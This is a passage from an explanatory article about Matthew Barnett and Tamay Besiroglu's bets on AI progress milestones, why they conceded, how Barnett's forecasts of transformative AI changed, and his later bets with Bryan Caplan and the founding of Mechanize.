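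The reader who worked with robots objected mainly to the time limit. Without it, and with the equipment known in advance, this person would have predicted success by 2030. Someone else believed that Boston Dynamics had already shown a robot doing the task in a 2016 video, only more slowly. The reply was that the robot in the video put just one cup in a dishwasher and one can in a bin, apparently using pre-programmed movements, and that the company did not seem to have reported an error rate.

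In March 2023 this was the only one of the seven predictions that Barnett still defended. He suspected that he and Besiroglu had been "fundamentally right" about it.

Robots have since come much closer to meeting the dishwashing milestone. In September 2025 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, and in January 2026 it showed one unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous run of about four minutes. Viewers can time such a video, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails, so it would not be admissible as evidence. These demonstrations do not establish that the milestone has been met, and probably no robot was reliable enough at the first deadline.

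Under the terms, if the bettors disagreed about whether a robot met the conditions, they would email the first author listed on the paper, blog post or video and ask. That would have left the decision to someone with an obvious interest in saying yes.

### Tesla's mistakes

For the self-driving milestone, Tesla itself had to publish the error rate of its full self-driving mode. The figure had to cover a reasonable mix of the weather and road conditions people normally drive in, and the cars had to be able, at least in theory, to travel between any two legal locations in the United States. A "major mistake" was one that would have led to a crash, a gross traffic violation, serious danger to life or a failure to arrive if nobody had intervened, so mistakes that a human driver caught in time also counted.

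Barnett wrote in March 2023 that he was not sure what he had been thinking with this prediction, since self-driving technology was already quite good and 100,000 miles is not very far. He had been aiming for something like human-level performance but had not worked out what that meant in miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year covers 100,000 in under eight years. A reader of the original offer had already asked whether most people would drive that far without a risky blunder.

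Tesla's safety reports give the distance that human-supervised cars drive per collision, but the bet concerns the distance per major mistake by the software. Suppose the software makes a major mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them. The cars will then crash once per million miles, which looks ten times better than the bet required, even though the software is ten times worse than required. Converting a collision rate into a mistake rate requires knowing how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they had not. Tesla's figures therefore don't establish that the milestone has been met.

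Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its crash record is better evidence about software because no driver can catch the software's mistakes, although remote staff can advise the cars. In 2022 one reader asked for the milestone to cover any self-driving service, naming Waymo and Aurora, but the published terms covered only Tesla. Waymo's cars would also have failed the geographical condition, since they operate only in areas the company has chosen. Waymo shows that a car can handle city traffic without a driver, but its cars carry lidar and radar while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so we can't infer from its success how often a Tesla would go wrong.

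### Missing ability or missing documents

The need for public evidence favoured Barnett and Besiroglu, because a feat that nobody documented could not count against them. This probably made little difference for the robot at the first deadline, because the machines were not ready. For the training run, the hardware existed by 2026, but either nobody had decided to spend that much on one model or someone had and did not disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell how far Tesla's software was to blame for its missed milestone and how far the lack of public evidence was. Tesla could examine what its cars were about to do each time a driver took over, but the collision rate would look much the same whether the software was nearly good enough or attentive drivers were preventing crashes.

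## Why the authors conceded, and how Barnett's views changed

Barnett lost confidence in the bets in the summer of 2022. After Google's Minerva scored just over 50% on MATH, he put the chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At the odds he and Besiroglu had accepted, those probabilities gave both bets an expected value of zero.

Minerva's score was only part of the reason. Barnett had just downloaded MATH and read the problems for himself, having previously relied on other people's descriptions and hand-picked examples. Some were so simple that Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, could solve them. His main conclusion was that the test was easy, and he moved his median date for AGI forward by only "a few years". (The median is the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived.)

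A commenter who was apparently one of the takers thought Barnett should have changed his mind more. A small model from 2019 had set the old record, and part of Minerva's improvement came from better prompts and cleaner data. The commenter concluded that the models of April 2022 had mathematical ability that nobody had yet drawn out, and offered a second bet at the same odds, with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying his mistake had been carelessness and that he didn't want to research a replacement. He also worried that losing would wreck his credibility, and pointed out that he had never been very confident of winning.

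### The December 2022 revision

By the end of the year Barnett agreed with much of what the commenter had said. He published *Updating my AI timelines* on 5 December 2022. A note at the top of the bet post dates his change of mind to 4 November, but the new post can't be from then because it discusses ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November. Barnett wrote that people had begun to see him as "a long AI timelines guy", which he had never intended.

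Barnett had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where each step requires a real inference and one mistake can ruin the whole chain. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that such reasoning was about as hard for them as summarising a document or following a plot, which they were already learning to do. He did not think ChatGPT was much more capable than its predecessors. He had got incoherent dialogue from earlier versions of GPT-3, but now realised that he had been bad at writing prompts.

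Barnett also thought he had underestimated the gains from larger training runs and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He gave more weight to the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines, and he counted that as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. He had once imagined that regulation would delay transformative AI (TAI) by 20 years, and now expected a delay of 3 to 10 years.

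Readers disagreed about that delay. One argued that regulation would mostly slow the use of AI in ordinary jobs and do little to slow the development of AI dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Another reckoned that a 100% tax on AI chips would delay AI by only months, because the effective computing power available for AI was doubling more than once a year. A third gave at least a 10% chance to controls severe enough to cut the computing power of the largest developers by more than 99%. A 99% cut is a factor of 100, or between six and seven doublings, so at more than one doubling a year developers would make it up in less than seven years, which is within Barnett's new range.

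His remaining reason was his own forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037 for TAI. He published it on 10 February 2023 as *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate the computation used to how well a model predicts text. The better a model predicts human writing, the more of its output a judge must read before being sure that no human wrote it. If each word shifts the judge's odds by 1% on average, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 99 to 1, or about 4,600 if a better model reduces the shift to 0.1%. The forecaster picks a length that seems to require human-level thought, such as that of a scientific paper, works out how much computation it would take to train a model whose text could pass as human at that length, and estimates when someone will be able to afford it. The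 weakest step is the choice of length, since nobody knows how long a text a model must be able to write convincingly before it could transform the economy.

Barnett trusted the model more than his intuition, but his overall median for TAI was 2047, ten years later than the model's. He defined TAI by growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, or an event of comparable significance. His overall median allowed for deliberate delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". If TAI is very distant in that 15% of cases, the overall forecast reaches 50% only when the forecast for the other 85% reaches 59%, which makes the median later. Assuming no such delays, catastrophes or fundamental error, Barnett would "weakly bet" on TAI before 2039. His most likely year was earlier, around 2035, because the possible delays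 stretched the late end of the forecast without moving its peak.

### Paying out early

In mid-March 2023 Barnett posted a retrospective under the original offer. He wrote that it had been "really bad in hindsight to make this bet", even for people with medium or long timelines, and that he was shocked to find poor reasoning behind almost every prediction. In a comment on the Manifold play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had failed to notice that existing trends would make him lose unless progress slowed a great deal. He could still imagine winning if researchers stopped publishing results on the chosen benchmarks. Researchers did stop publishing results on APPS, and largely stopped publishing MMLU's separate subject scores, but they did not stop publishing MATH results soon enough.

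One reader was surprised that so few people had accepted such generous terms when so many LessWrong users professed short timelines, and wondered whether those users believed what they said. Barnett answered that few people had realised how weak some of the benchmarks were. A simpler reason was that the first two takers had used up the money on offer.

Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not think he had lost yet, but he thought he very likely would, and that any win would probably be on a technicality. He preferred to settle immediately and did not ask Besiroglu to do the same.

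Some readers thought the bet was closer to being lost than Barnett did. One called it "almost certain" that GPT-4 had met the MMLU milestone and that someone would soon meet the one for a billion-dollar training run. Barnett rightly doubted both claims, replying that GPT-4's 86.4% was only an average and that he didn't expect OpenAI to spend more than $1 billion on one model very soon. Another reader pointed out that a list of weak milestones doesn't guarantee a loss, because progress on all of them depends partly on general improvement in AI, and a broad slowdown could have held back the whole list.

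Helm-Burger accepted early payment but asked to keep the option of reversing it "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor", meaning if AI progress was slower than he feared. He promised to spend the money on equipment for his AI safety research. He later confirmed that both Barnett and Besiroglu had paid him. Besiroglu had taken another nine months to concede, and he and Barnett gave no reason in the note recording his concession, dated 23 December 2023.

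Barnett and Besiroglu gave up very little by conceding. In September 2024, Manifold put their chance of winning the 2030 bet at 1.9%. They would have gained $1,500 by winning and paid $500 by losing, a difference of $2,000, so waiting was worth about $38. For the 2026 bet, their chance was 9% and the difference was $1,000, so waiting was worth about $90. By February 2025, their chance of winning the 2026 bet was 8%.

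### Two thresholds for AGI

Barnett's median date for TAI was 2047 both before and after he conceded. When a reader asked why it hadn't changed, he said that people who give AGI timelines often mean something much weaker than he does. Over the previous two years, he said, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

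Barnett said he still had the same basic model, in which impressive software could take a long time to change the world because of, for example, regulation or a war. But the interval between his two thresholds, similar to the "huge gap" he had described in April 2022, had shrunk from about 40 years to 22. He also saw a good chance of no major delays, in which case the transformation would come in the 2030s.

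### The dispute over what losing implied

The reader had argued that the bet was meant to test the fire-alarm post's claim that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. If at most one milestone had occurred by 2026, Barnett and Besiroglu would have treated the claim as refuted. The reader thought that Barnett, having conceded, should now accept the claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029.

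This doesn't follow. If short timelines make two milestones nearly certain, then failing to reach two is strong evidence against short timelines, but reaching two is strong evidence for them only if it would have been unlikely under long timelines. For illustration, suppose someone initially gives short timelines a 30% probability and thinks two milestones would have a 95% chance of occurring by the deadline if timelines are short. The table gives that person's probability of short timelines after two milestones occur, for different chances of two occurring under long timelines.

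| Chance of two milestones if timelines are long | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 34% |

In the middle row, the calculation is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for short timelines and 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 for long ones, and 0.285 is 45% of the total. A win for Barnett and Besiroglu would have been far more informative than a loss, because under the same assumptions it would have lowered the probability of short timelines from 30% to about 4%.

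The middle and bottom rows are closest to what Barnett believed in 2022. He had long timelines but still put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. Losing could have raised a 30% belief in short timelines to 90% only if the chance of two milestones being met under long timelines was less than 5%, and he thought it was much higher.

AI systems had met two milestones by July 2025, well ahead of 2030, which does support short timelines. If that was 80% likely under short timelines and 25% likely under long ones, the same 30% probability of short timelines would rise to 58%. But when the reader made this argument in March 2023, nobody had shown that AI had met any milestone, so the only new evidence was a forecast by Barnett, who had already revised his timelines in December.

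About three years after the fire-alarm post, another commenter wrote that the post had been right, that the pushback had been wrong and that "people who disagreed with this post lost their bets". The commenter also thought effective altruists might have been better off using their influence earlier to warn about AI. Someone else agreed about the timelines but pointed out that the commenter had named no concrete action. The bet could not have settled whether raising an alarm would do any good, because none of its milestones measured that.

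Barnett's defence assumes that people can hold long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI published results from a survey that asked 421 people to forecast scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and to say when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Expectations about the two were somewhat correlated. People who expected such machines before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

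The results, though, favoured neither group. On a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, people who expected the machines earlier averaged −0.014 for accuracy, and people who expected them later averaged 0.059. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. This only partly supports Barnett, because half of the respondents expected the machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so few people in the later group can have had timelines as long as his.

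### Bets on faster progress

Two months before he conceded, Barnett made a bet on the opposite side, against Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, which Caplan took as another case of a new technology failing to live up to its promise. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choosing gets an A or A- on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, taking each one once. Each side staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. He can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam or its grading is unfair. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

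GPT-4 took the same midterm about three months later and scored 73 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He first suspected that his published answers had got into the training data. To check, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, and it got the highest score in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

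Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he would owe. Barnett had faced similar prospects in his own bet and paid at once, although neither bet required early payment. Traders on Manifold later put Caplan's chance at 7%.

Barnett and Caplan's second bet, from July 2023, uses Barnett's growth test for TAI. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if real gross world product in any year before 2043 exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Caplan would then pay him whatever $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023 are worth by then. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in a world of explosive growth. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders for twice the stakes, which he can also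 win if world energy consumption makes the same jump.

At those odds Barnett needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. His median of 2047 implied a chance somewhat under 50%, so he had good reason to accept. He argued that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, because factories can build computers quickly and copying software costs almost nothing. Caplan replied that shortages, distribution and above all politics would get in the way, and asked how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. But the bet requires growth of only 30%. In September 2024 Manifold traders gave Barnett a 23% chance of winning.

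### The estimates of 2025 and Mechanize

Erdil and Barnett compared their timelines on an Epoch AI podcast in March 2025. By then Barnett thought his were probably among the shortest at the organisation. He expected economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's median was about 35 years. For growth above 30%, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, so about 2045 or a little later. That is almost the same as his December 2022 estimate, even though an AI had met the MATH milestone in the meantime.

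Barnett thought AI might have the necessary abilities in 10 to 15 years, or sooner. But he was only 70–80% sure that affordable AI as good as humans at everything would produce 30% growth, and that doubt pushed his median date for such growth later. These figures predate the models of 2026, and he may have changed his mind since.

Barnett and Erdil both expected AI to affect the economy mostly through ordinary work, and much less through brilliant research. They also thought ordinary skills might be harder to automate than mathematics. People differ enormously at chess, but nearly everyone can handle objects well, which suggests that evolution has refined that ability over a very long time. Barnett proposed assembling IKEA furniture as a reasonable test for AI. This resembles loading a dishwasher, the one prediction in the bet that he had still defended in 2023.

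Barnett also asked Erdil why someone whose every revision brings the forecast date closer should not "update all the way", a question that applied to Barnett too. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Erdil said he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, and Barnett said his own early guess had been the late 21st century. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Several small moves towards earlier dates are consistent with this if there was also a chance of a large move the other way, such as if progress stalled, but a long run of moves in one direction is still a reason to suspect bias.

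Besiroglu's timelines seem to have stayed longer than Barnett's. In April 2025, he and Erdil were interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who titled the opening section "AGI will take another 3 decades". Yet when Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett launched Mechanize that month, they wrote that fully automating labour would probably lead to explosive economic growth.

Mechanize sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks such as fixing software. Each attempt receives a grade, which is used to train the model. The company began with software engineering. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Another critic objected that people from a safety-minded research group were now working to bring powerful AI sooner. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent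 in proposed $1.5B deal* reported that Google was seeking the company's technology and staff.
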